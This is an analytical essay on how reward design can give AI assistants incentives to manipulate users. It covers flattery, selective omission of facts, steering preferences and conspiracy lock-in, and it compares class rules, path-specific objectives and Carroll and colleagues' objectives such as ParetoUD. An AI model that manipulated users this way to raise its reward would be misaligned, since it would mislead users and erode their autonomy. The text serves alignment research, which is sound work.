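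Any exemption also gives the AI a motive to use whatever falls under it. Suppose the assistant with the manuscript can send the user five reminders that formatting would be easier. Together they raise the probability that he switches from 0.2 to 0.8, and each reduces the reward by 0.2. The user knows exactly what the assistant is doing, so the hidden-influence rule leaves the reminders ranked. The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 − 1 = 7.8 with the reminders and 5.2 without them, so the AI sends them. Disclosure can become a similar loophole, because an assistant that announced its flattery beforehand would be free to prefer flattering people.

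### True facts, selectively told

The assistant that left out the noise told the user nothing false. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone keeps a person off a plane by describing real, recent crashes. Even information given for a person's benefit can raise the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nutrition labels may lead shoppers to give health more weight than taste. Surgeons may sway patients by quoting survival rates instead of death rates.

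One defence is that every answer has to select what to present and how. Even a doctor who gives both figures has to put one first. Against this, the encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. In the same way, having to select something doesn't excuse selecting it for its effect on the listener.

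This reply works for people because we can blame Jones for his purpose. It is less useful for a class rule, since an assistant that left out the noise to keep its message short and one that left it out to steer the user might send the same message. The accounts disagree about whether that message is manipulative. It doesn't bypass the user's reason, because he reasons well from the facts he has. The omission is hidden from him, but he could discover the noise by visiting the flat in the evening, and whether that counts as easy is debatable. Trickery accounts differ over whose standards apply. If the assistant wrongly thinks noise doesn't matter to this user, accounts that use the influencer's own standards won't count the message as manipulation, while accounts that use objective standards may.

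Facts interact, which causes problems if a designer counts an omission as misleading whenever adding the missing fact would change the person's choice. Suppose hearing about the noise would move the user to the damp flat, but also hearing that its landlord plans to sell would move him back. The original answer would look misleading if the designer added only the noise, but no longer would once he added the landlord's plans. With twenty facts, there are more than a million possible selections, many of which could lead to different choices.

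It seems better to compare the user's choice with the one he would make if he knew all the facts. Under this test, the assistant can give a short answer as long as it leads him to the same flat. But it can also lead him there with an irrelevant fact, which Renzo would still call manipulation, because the user does what he has reason to do but for the wrong reason. The assistant also has to predict what the user would want if he knew everything, so the test depends on a judgement about what he cares about as well as on the facts.

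The trickery account does help when the assistant mentions the noise once and then writes three paragraphs about mould. On Dietrich and List's model, it was unclear whether this changed the user's basic preferences. A designer who uses the trickery account doesn't need to settle that, because the account already counts the user's disproportionate focus on mould as a fault, but someone still has to decide how much attention mould deserves.

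### The tutor and the flatterer

The tutor's pupil came to enjoy mathematics through well-chosen problems, early success and perhaps the tutor's own enthusiasm. The novelist came to accept weaker chapters in much the same way, through repeated pleasant experiences. Nobody gave either of them an argument for the change, and both may have been unaware of it at the time.

An account that considers only whether the influence was rational or hidden therefore has to treat the tutor and the flatterer alike. If a designer marks both influences as unranked, the AI loses its reason to prefer good lessons to dull ones. If the designer marks neither, the AI still has a motive to flatter. Telling the pupil in advance that he might come to like mathematics could make the lessons legitimate, but a warning about flattery might not protect the novelist from it.

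The trickery account can separate the pupil from the novelist. Mathematics is worth enjoying, so the pupil's pleasure suits it, while the novelist's satisfaction doesn't suit chapters that are worse than her earlier ones. But this distinction depends on judging the worth of mathematics and of her chapters. An AI that mistakes her careless new work for a bold change of style will treat its own praise as honest. An AI with odd tastes might conclude that enjoying chess suits everyone and enjoying football doesn't, and it would then be free to steer people towards chess.

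Defining manipulation by its effect on autonomy still requires such judgements. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later widens her career options and makes her better at self-reflection. The student may end up more autonomous overall, but it would have been better to persuade her honestly. It is probably safest to reward an AI tutor for the quality of its lessons and the pupil's understanding, but not for the pupil's enjoyment.

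### Why the rule has to record the route

Suppose a designer wants to exempt honest argument, so that the AI can prefer an honestly persuaded user to an unpersuaded one. Three trajectories from the manuscript example show why the designer can't do this just by describing the changes that honest argument could produce and treating them as acceptable.

| Trajectory | Instructions at steps 1 and 2 | Value |
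|---|---|---|
| N: no influence | citations, citations | 8 |
| H: honest argument for formatting | citations, formatting | 11 |
| M: manipulation towards formatting | citations, formatting | 13 |

The exemption puts H in the same class as N. The user goes through the same instructions and ends with the same preferences in H and M, so a rule based only on the instructions and final preferences puts H and M in the same class. Sharing a class is transitive, so M shares a class with N, and the AI prefers manipulating the user to leaving him alone. This holds even if the AI has no honest argument to offer, because its preference for M over N doesn't depend on whether H is available.

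The problem arises even without classes. As with tolerances, transitivity alone requires an AI to prefer M to N if it prefers M to H and H to N. Lowering M's value to 10 would remove that argument, because the AI would then prefer H to both M and N. But a preferential gap has to persist when an option is improved, and raising M to 12 would restore the preference for M over N.

The designer could drop the exemption, but that would also remove the AI's motive to argue honestly. The designer could instead keep all three trajectories in one class and penalise M, but would then have to recognise manipulation and set a large enough penalty. The remaining option is to classify trajectories by how the change came about, putting N and H in one class and M in another. The AI can then prefer honest argument to silence without preferring manipulation to silence.

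This leaves H and M unranked against each other, so an AI that can choose directly between persuading the user honestly and manipulating him will sometimes manipulate him. If the gap is wide enough, no penalty on M prevents this. A small penalty helps only when outcomes are uncertain, because classwise dominance can then rule out the slanted reply, as it did earlier.

The record also can't be so detailed that two wordings of the same honest argument fall in different classes. The designer has to group routes into honest and manipulative ones, which again requires a definition.

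Many real conversations mix legitimate persuasion with manipulation. Suppose a sound argument would persuade half of all users, flattery would persuade half, and the two effects are independent. An assistant that uses both persuades 75%. A third of those users needed the argument, a third needed the flattery, and a third would have switched with either one alone. The transcripts might be identical in all three groups. The designer could mark every change that followed flattery as manipulation, but that would include changes produced by a good argument that happened to come with a polite compliment. Marking only the changes that needed flattery requires knowing what each user would have done without it.

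### What does an AI intend?

The route also includes the AI's reasons for acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that applies to AI systems and doesn't assume anything about consciousness. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he could get the money without it, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice were certain to lose her car anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

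Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent's reason for choosing π over π̂ lies in Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y taking the values it would have under π].

The definition allows Y to be fixed in only some circumstances. It also excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of variables or circumstances would be enough.

In the manuscript example, persuasion gives an expected reward of 7.8. If the user would switch just as often without it, silence would give 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the AI would have no reason to persuade him. The AI therefore intends some of the switches. By contrast, the assistant would still have reason to answer the impatient user promptly even if she were going to become impatient anyway, so it doesn't intend her impatience.

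The definition also counts means to an end as intended. If the tutor's reward is the pupil's examination mark, and enjoyment makes the pupil practise more, then the tutor intends the enjoyment. Intention therefore doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation, although it does separate means from side effects.

Ward and colleagues also propose a test of intent that needs no access to the AI's goals. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the AI behaves differently. They tried this on the since-superseded GPT-4. When a user who feared he was having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised aspirin if he wasn't allergic. By this test, the model had intended to get help on its way.

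An auditor could do the same with the two flats by telling the assistant that the user has already signed for the noisy one. If the assistant then mentions the noise, it probably left that out earlier to influence his choice. But the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. It probably refused because the extra sentence revealed what the text was for, but a naive application of the test would conclude that the model had intended to teach him.

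Intention is an awkward basis for a class rule because an AI's intentions depend on its preferences, which the class rule is supposed to determine. Suppose the rule separates trajectories only when the AI intends the user's switch. If the trajectories are separated, the AI gains nothing from the switch and doesn't intend it, so the rule should put them together. But if they are together, the AI prefers the switch and causes it on purpose, so the rule should separate them. A designer could avoid this circularity by using the intentions of a fixed reference agent, such as one that maximises summed reward, but that would put the good tutor's lessons back in the unranked region.

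Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to intend to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the method. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries many versions of a website and keeps whichever sells most. Such an algorithm could easily arrive at designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Klenk's account handles this case better, since he takes manipulation to be influence exerted without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the person.

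Klenk's account also points to a drawback of preferential gaps. A gap between honest and manipulative routes removes an AI's motive to manipulate, but it also means that the AI doesn't care, in that choice, whether it reveals reasons to the user. Klenk considers this kind of carelessness characteristic of manipulation.

### Removing the incentive along one path

A designer can target the AI's reasons without a rule about classes of influence. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) train an agent to ignore any reward it gains by changing "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are one example.

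The method works with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's action to the things it affects and from those to its reward. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if some path of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same requirement. Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows into the delicate state when they calculate the reward. If Z is the delicate state and ā is a default action, they score each action a by

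U(a, Z_ā),

the reward that a would bring if the delicate state developed as it would under ā.

In the manuscript example, suppose the user's instruction is delicate and silence is the default. The AI scores persuasion as though the only users who switched were those who would have switched anyway. The totals are the same as with fixed class weights, 4.2 for persuasion and 5.2 for silence, so the AI stays silent. Unlike fixed weights, this method also corrects for the scholars who made persuasion look good by staying behind. It compares each user with what that user would have done by default, so persuasion loses 1 for every user and gains nothing from sorting them.

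Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent that scores its options as though the person would stay on the path has no reason to push them, so it takes the long way. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short way.

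The method handles the cases of the tutor and the impatient user better than classes do. If the pupil's enjoyment is delicate, the tutor gets no credit for raising marks through enjoyment. Good lessons also raise marks by helping the pupil understand, so the tutor still prefers them to dull ones, with enjoyment as a side effect. Classes based on enjoyment would have left good and dull lessons unranked. The assistant can likewise prefer prompt answers without gaining anything from the impatience they cause.

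The drawback is that the AI ignores even bad side effects. Even if the user's belief about the flats is delicate, an assistant that gains slightly from shorter answers still never mentions the noise, as under classwise dominance. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to have bad effects on it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already encounter influences in many directions. But they also say this could fail if the content that most interests a user would also radicalise him.

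Their second experiment shows an unstable case. They simulated a population of recommenders serving ten types of user, who grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they showed users the same topics more often.

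In principle, a path-specific objective could also take into account how the AI influences the user. The designer would count influence that runs from the AI's argument through the user's beliefs to his instruction, and exclude influence that runs from flattery through his mood. This would give the AI an incentive to argue honestly but not to flatter. But the designer would need a causal model that separates moods from beliefs, and Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI may not represent people with such boundaries. Farquhar and colleagues add that experiments alone generally can't identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. The AI could also still use false claims to change the user's beliefs, unless the designer separated true beliefs from false ones.

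### Laws and developers' rules

Lawmakers and developers have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation even though philosophers haven't agreed on how to do it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's decisions, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition therefore depends on both how the influence works and what it results in.

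In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) interpreted the phrase "purposefully manipulative" before the Act became law. They recommended judging techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, but warned against relying too heavily on covertness because guilt trips can manipulate people openly. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system's intention to manipulate can come from its designer, and suggests foreseeable harm, as in negligence, as another possible standard. It also points out that small harms add up, as when people lose years to unwanted scrolling.

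A harm threshold makes sense in a law that punishes companies, because courts shouldn't have to deal with every slanted answer. But it would make a poor class rule, because a noisy flat or a weaker novel probably isn't significant harm, so the AI could still prefer to manipulate people in either case. Like an AI with a tolerance for small shifts, it would have a motive to use any influence that stayed below the threshold.

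Developers' rules also cover less serious cases. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document on how its models should behave, commits the company not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. This commitment concerns what people do with the models, so it wouldn't by itself settle whether a tutor may encourage enjoyment. The document also says that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in OpenAI's own consumer products. That directly supports the warfarin warning, whether or not the warning counts as persuasion.

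*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, generally favours good judgement over strict rules. It reserves clear rules mainly for cases where errors are serious enough to make predictability essential, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Judgement suits the tutor and the flatterer, because they differ in details that a short rule would miss. A class rule could likewise let an AI judge which routes were honest. But if training also rewards the AI for what users do after it persuades them, the AI may learn to judge its own persuasion too generously. The designer would then need to get those judgements from a source that gains nothing from the result.

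## Can the person's own judgement settle which influences are legitimate?

An AI may judge its own persuasion too generously, so a designer might ask the person it persuaded instead. If the trainee lawyer thinks the assistant's argument was fair, the designer may not need a theory of manipulation. The class rule would put trajectories with and without an influence in the same class if she approves of the influence, and in different classes if she objects to it.

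The difficulty is that the influence may also have changed her judgement. She could judge it before it happens or afterwards. She could say which preferences she would like to have, or the designer could estimate what she would think if she knew more. The table shows what each of these four judgements would probably be in the six cases.

| Case | What most designers would want | Judged before | Judged after | Judged by what the person wants to want | Judged by a better-informed self |
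|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning stops the ibuprofen order | Ranked | Approves of warnings, objects to losing the order | Approves | No view, as only his beliefs changed | Approves |
| An argument leads the trainee lawyer to teaching | Unclear | May object | Approves | Depends on whether she wants to keep an open mind | Depends on which of her values the designer keeps |
| Lessons make the pupil enjoy mathematics | Ranked | Doesn't care | Approves | Approves, if he wishes he liked it | Probably approves |
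| Praise leads the novelist to accept weaker chapters | Unranked | Objects | Approves | Objects, unless the praise changed this too | Objects, if she still cares about quality |
| The assistant leaves out the noise in one flat | Unranked | No view, as he doesn't know about the noise | Approves until the first noisy night | No view, as his wants didn't change | Objects |
| Prompt answers make the user impatient | Ranked | May object | Approves | Probably objects | Unclear |

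### Judging before the change

An AI can't have tampered with a judgement that someone made before meeting it. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the examples of Bob and Diana, turn this idea into an objective for an AI, which they call initial reward. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. Under this objective, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when it meets him, it keeps showing him conspiracies. If he somehow returns to his natural state, it converts him again, although he no longer wants this. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for new scores from time to time might not help, because the AI would have kept him a conspiracy theorist and he would ask for more of the same.

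In another of their examples, a robot and a person cook together in a video game. The person starts out caring only about the score and delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy whatever task she does. If she puts even one onion in a pot, she will want to spend more time on onions, and her original preferences will be less well satisfied. A robot that serves those preferences therefore stops her from putting the onion in the pot, even when adding it would raise the score.

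People can also be wrong about the facts beforehand. The user on warfarin wants his ibuprofen, so if the designer asked him whether the assistant should get him to cancel the order, he would say no. Asking about kinds of influence works better than asking about results, since most people would agree in advance to hear about dangers they don't know of. The trainee lawyer can't give such clear permission, because she doesn't know how a good argument about her working day would affect her.

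### Judging after the change

The person's later judgement has a long history in debates about nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented without removing any. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses the test Thaler and Sunstein proposed for governments, which is whether a nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony* (Sunstein and Paul, 2024) mentions two possible reasons to give people's own judgements this authority. Doing so may respect those judgements, and it may promote people's welfare, because they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice made them better off.

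The test gives a sensible answer for the warfarin warning. It does worse when a nudge changes what someone values, since that change may be the only reason the person approves. Pettigrew credits this objection to an earlier paper by Paul and Sunstein.

In Bob's example, suppose the AI acts once and Bob then scores the result. If the AI shows him conspiracies, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the result 100, compared with 10 if it does nothing. An AI that maximises his final score will therefore convert him even if it can act only once, whereas one that maximises the sum of his scores at each step will do so only if it has at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues think the standard method of training language models on human ratings resembles the final-score objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. They suggest this may help explain why models flatter people.

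Approval can also depend on when somebody asks for it. Sunstein's example is a patient, Thomas, who will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way his doctor nudges him. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a reply from the economist Robert Sugden. Thomas agrees to the operation with his doctor's description in mind, but he may wish he had refused if he then reads a medical website that describes it in the opposite way. Sugden concludes that Sunstein is wrong to think the nudge changes Thomas's preferences, because they may depend on the description in front of him.

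A designer could deal with cases like this by waiting to see whether the person objects. The user with the noisy flat will probably object after a month there, and Thomas may object once he has read both descriptions. Waiting doesn't help with the novelist, whose lower standards may last for the rest of her career.

The test doesn't help with the trainee lawyer either. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that it gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with their choices either way. The trainee might be equally glad to have become a teacher or a lawyer. If a class rule relied on her later approval, it would put both careers in one class, and the AI could steer her towards whichever brought it more reward. Paul and Sunstein think that standards of welfare might settle such cases, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether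 the goods involved are comparable.

Keswani and colleagues studied how people's choices about kidney patients varied. They think training methods that give the most weight to a person's latest choices could suit legitimate changes, and methods designed to tolerate noise could suit random variation, but developers would first need to know which had occurred.

### Asking people what they want to want

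People also have preferences about their own preferences. The novelist may want to keep holding her chapters to a high standard, and the impatient user may wish she were more patient. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting each reward function also score changes from one cognitive state to another. This would add useful information, such as that Diana may want to become someone who exercises even when she is too tired to want a nudge, or that Bob may be horrified at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist.

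Many people have no preferences about their own preferences, however. The pupil who wants only to pass his exam may never have wondered whether he would like to enjoy mathematics. An AI can also change these preferences along with the ones they are about. The assistant that praises every draft might also persuade the novelist that her old standards were a kind of anxiety she is better off without. She would then accept weaker chapters and be glad that she does. The designer could ask which preferences about her preferences she would like to have, but the AI could influence her answer to that too.

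Carroll and colleagues cite a reply by the economist David George, who argues that changes mostly affect ordinary preferences and leave preferences about preferences alone. Even when both change, he thinks the second kind can still help to assess welfare, as long as the two don't change together. This reply is reasonable for advertising or habit, but weaker for an AI that earns reward from people's approval, because the AI would be rewarded for making both kinds of preference change together.

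Asking for consent causes a similar problem. Suppose the assistant with the manuscript may try to persuade the user to switch tasks only if he agrees to hear its views on his priorities. Once he agrees, persuasion raises the assistant's expected reward from 5.2 to 7.8. If a neutral question wins his agreement 30% of the time and a slanted one 90% of the time, asking the slanted question instead raises the assistant's expected reward by 0.6 × 2.6 = 1.56. The designer can remove this motive by treating consent as an instruction, so that trajectories with and without consent fall in different classes. But the assistant will still sometimes ask the slanted question if doing so doesn't lower its reward.

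### Asking a better-informed self

Someone who knew more might be a better judge than the actual person is at any time. The philosopher Richard Brandt described such an ideal observer as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing about what an AI should ultimately aim for, proposed asking what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

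Like the earlier methods that correct people's beliefs, this judge handles the flats well but has trouble with the trainee lawyer, because facts alone don't settle what she should care about. If the designer keeps her present values fixed and adds only facts, she may still choose law. If the designer also lets her imagine each life vividly, her values may change, and the result may depend on which life she imagines first, so several well-informed versions of her may disagree.

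The other conditions involve choices too. The calm Diana might be Diana on the couch or Diana just after a run. To decide which of them is closer to the person she wishes she were, we have to decide which of her values count.

Nobody can interview a person's ideal self, so the AI has to predict what that self would say. If the AI gains from a particular answer, its predictions may be biased towards that answer, and avoiding such bias was the reason for asking the person. If the designer rewards the AI for satisfying this predicted self, the AI has an incentive to move the actual person towards whatever it predicts.

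### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. Most of them differ in which cognitive state scores each step.

| Objective | What the AI aims for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | High scores from the person as they are at each step | It converts Bob, because he scores conspiracies highly afterwards |
| Final reward | High scores for every step from the person as they end up | Any influence can pay if the person approves of it at the end |
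| Initial reward | High scores for every step from the person as they started | It can lock in the person's first views |
| Natural shifts reward | High scores from the person as they would have become without the AI | It makes Derek a poet, and he is miserable |
| Constrained real-time reward | High real-time scores without altering how the person changes | Inaction is often the only option left |
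| Myopic reward | A high score for the next step only | It still serves clickbait, and it can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | High scores from one cognitive state that the designer chooses | Someone has to choose that state, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable cognitive state rates below inaction | Inaction is often the only such policy |

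Real-time reward has a further flaw that makes the last objective more appealing. Suppose influence moves a person from a first state, where she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, to a second state, where she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction in both states, but over three steps inaction totals 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore influences her against the wishes of both selves, because the second self scores everything higher. Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect her autonomy when all her possible selves agree, though an economist might say that the influence leaves her better off.

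### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD doesn't require the designer to choose one judge. Carroll and colleagues adapted it from game theory, where a deal has to leave every party willing to take part. In their version, the parties are all the cognitive states that the person could reach under some policy. Write EU_θ(π) for the expected total score of policy π as judged from state θ. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

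EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is again the inaction policy. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good from every state and better from some. The AI may influence people under this rule, and nobody has to say which influences are legitimate.

Bob's scores show how strict it is. Natural Bob gives a step 10 without conspiracies and −100 with them, while influenced Bob gives −100 and 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

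| Steps with conspiracies | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Natural Bob rates every other policy below inaction, so only inaction passes, however long the run. If the AI shows conspiracies in n of H steps, natural Bob's total is 10H − 110n, which is less than 10H unless n is zero. The same is true if the AI chooses at random, with n as the expected number of steps in which it shows conspiracies.

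Influenced Bob rates inaction worst of all, but he can't veto it, because the rule compares everything else with inaction. If Bob's feed had been full of conspiracies anyway and the designer had treated that feed as inaction, Bob could have vetoed every improvement, and only conspiracies at every step would have passed. The rule therefore protects whatever baseline the designer chooses, whether that baseline is good or bad.

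Inaction is also the only policy that passes for Diana and for Derek, the would-be poet. The rule does allow an AI to help Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would rate either career above staying undecided, and would still do so after becoming a cook or a teacher, so the AI may encourage either one.

In a fourth, less reassuring example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him more anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues report that ParetoUD recommends this, though they find it hard to say whether it is desirable. Charlie gets the water he originally wanted, but once he is anxious he scores his situation at −5, compared with −1 before. Unanimous approval of a policy doesn't make it legitimate to carry it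 out by frightening someone.

The veto also becomes stricter as AI systems become more persuasive. Suppose an assistant could convince the user on warfarin that it must never question his orders. That state of mind would then be reachable, and in it he would object to the warning. A designer could exclude states that only manipulation can produce, but would first have to define manipulation. Kanwal and Tran draw a similar lesson from ParetoUD. They think caution makes alignment trivial unless designers also add a standard for evaluating how preferences change.

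Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too conservative. They suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, developers may need to ask whether to build the system at all. That seems right for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but not for one that nudges Diana to exercise.

### Two kinds of incomplete ranking

Unanimity among possible selves and the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both rank some policies and leave others unranked, but they behave differently, as Taylor's choice shows. Suppose the scores are as follows.

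| Outcome | Undecided Taylor | Taylor as a cook | Taylor as a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays stuck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Becomes a cook | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Becomes a teacher | 5 | 4 | 8 |

All three selves rank both careers above staying stuck, so an AI that follows unanimity has a motive to influence Taylor. It doesn't rank the two careers against each other, because the cook and the teacher disagree. But it will rank them if one career improves so much that all three selves prefer it. If a restaurant's offer adds 5 to every score for cooking, even Taylor as a teacher prefers cooking by 9 to 8, and the AI steers Taylor towards cooking.

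If a class rule put the three outcomes in separate classes, the AI would have no motive to get Taylor unstuck or to recommend cooking, however good the restaurant's offer was. But the AI would rank all outcomes within a class, even those that Taylor's possible selves disagreed about.

The gaps under unanimity are therefore mirroring gaps, though the disagreements they mirror are between a person's possible selves. They suit a designer who wants the AI to give help that none of those selves would regret, but they are less suited to preventing steering.

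### Weighing the selves

A veto is one way to combine selves who disagree. Another is to give each self a weight, as Pettigrew does in his account of how people should make decisions that will change their values. A person choosing a career would take a weighted average of what her different selves value. Some philosophers, including Paul, have argued that such choices have no rational basis, because the person has no neutral standpoint from which to compare the selves.

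The AI's choice depends on how the designer weights the two selves. Suppose natural Bob gets a weight of w and influenced Bob gets 1 − w. Over three steps, showing conspiracies every time has a weighted total of 300 − 600w, while doing nothing has 330w − 300. With equal weights, these totals are 0 and −135, so the AI converts Bob. It leaves him alone only if natural Bob's weight is above about 0.65. Diana's example has the same scores, so a designer who wants the AI to nudge her would have to keep the weight of her tired self below that figure. The designer has to know which self deserves more weight before the average is useful.

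Pettigrew is mainly concerned with how people should decide for themselves, and they can choose their own weights. Letting an AI choose the weights for somebody else, or influence the person who chooses them, is harder to justify. Carroll and colleagues think his account is a significant step forward but raise two problems. Even reasonable weights may produce inconsistent plans if people reconsider them at every decision. It also isn't clear how to separate the weight Bob gives to a future self from what he already values, since his present scores may include his view of that self.

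Pettigrew proposes that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe their unanimity rule as a generalisation of this condition, but Pettigrew's version is easier to satisfy. He distinguishes what someone values at one moment from what she values overall, after giving some weight to her other selves, and requires only the overall judgement to be favourable. The trainee lawyer might prefer law today and still approve of an argument for teaching, because she gives some weight to the teacher she could become. The novelist would probably object to flattery beforehand, so flattery would fail this condition.

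A person's approval both before and after a change is better evidence that the influence was legitimate than approval at only one of those times. The two judgements don't help when the person can't imagine the change beforehand, or when the AI can influence the first judgement as well as the second. An assistant that talks to someone every day has usually influenced them before anyone asks for the first judgement.

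### Who directed the change?

The researcher Nora Ammann judges a change in preferences by self-determination, or how far the person directed the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. She compares a man who suspects that there is more to jazz than he can hear, and spends weeks listening until he loves it, with a woman who comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong with the second case.

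She treats this as a starting point and admits that some cases fall in between. In one, a recommender system shows someone jazz videos until they are obsessed with jazz. They could have stopped watching, but they never set out to like jazz, and the system may have made stopping harder.

The criterion helps with the trainee lawyer. Her change of career is largely her own if she can ask for the opposing argument and take a month to think, but not if the assistant plays on her fear the night before a deadline. The cases of the pupil and the novelist are less clear, since neither set out to change. The pupil could ask for different lessons and the novelist for harsher comments, but someone who hasn't noticed a change has little reason to stop it. A designer who relied on the possibility of stopping would give the AI a motive to offer ways to stop that people rarely use.

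Ammann also thinks that blocking a legitimate change can harm people. She argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that designers must make sure AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change them would restrict their freedom even if it never manipulated anyone. People have also often been wrong about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

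An AI can block change without aiming to. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes how explicit measures of a value can narrow what people notice. A student who watches her grades may stop noticing whether she is curious, and then be less likely to discover that the grades leave something out. An AI that selects job applicants by a firm's written criteria could have a similar effect. A human recruiter might realise from meeting an unusual applicant that the firm needs something else, but the AI would have filtered that applicant out.

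Preferential gaps remove only one of the two dangers. An AI with a gap between the trainee's possible careers gains nothing by keeping her in law, unlike the cooking robot, which gains by keeping the onion out of the pot. But the AI also gains nothing by keeping her options open. If listing only law firms makes its answers slightly quicker whatever she later decides, classwise dominance favours the shorter list, even though she may then never think of teaching. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward the AI for mentioning alternatives under her original instruction, much as with the warfarin warning.

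A harder objection to self-determination is that people sometimes choose to give up control. Someone might freely accept a million dollars to take the first dose of a drug that makes them slightly more violent, knowing that each dose will also weaken their wish to stop. They could sign an agreement that forbids further doses, but their later self might want to break it, and enforcing it would take away that self's control. Such commitments aren't always bad, though, since a person crossing a narrow bridge may be safer if they can't stop halfway.

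A defender of the criterion can accept that it will rule out some good changes, because abandoning it would allow much worse ones. But this doesn't settle which self should have control. Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered what changing preferences mean for autonomy.

Carroll and colleagues give an example that an ordinary assistant might face. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her a burger. The assistant must choose between respecting her earlier plan and respecting her current wish. The schedule rule leaves the AI with no motive to make her ask for either, but it doesn't determine which instruction applies once she has given both.

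One compromise is to let Alice cancel the first instruction with a day's notice. A passing craving then wouldn't undo her plan, and she could still abandon the plan if she had really changed her mind. She should choose the length of the delay herself, at a time when she isn't hungry.

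## How well do people and models recognise manipulation in practice?

People may be poor judges of an influence that has already changed them, so a designer could instead have outside raters mark manipulative conversations and train a model on their labels. The class rule would then separate trajectories wherever that model detected manipulation, and the designer would not need to define manipulation. This could work only if raters largely agree, and if the influence they mark is the influence that changes people's minds.

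### Do raters agree with one another?

Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of paired ratings that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

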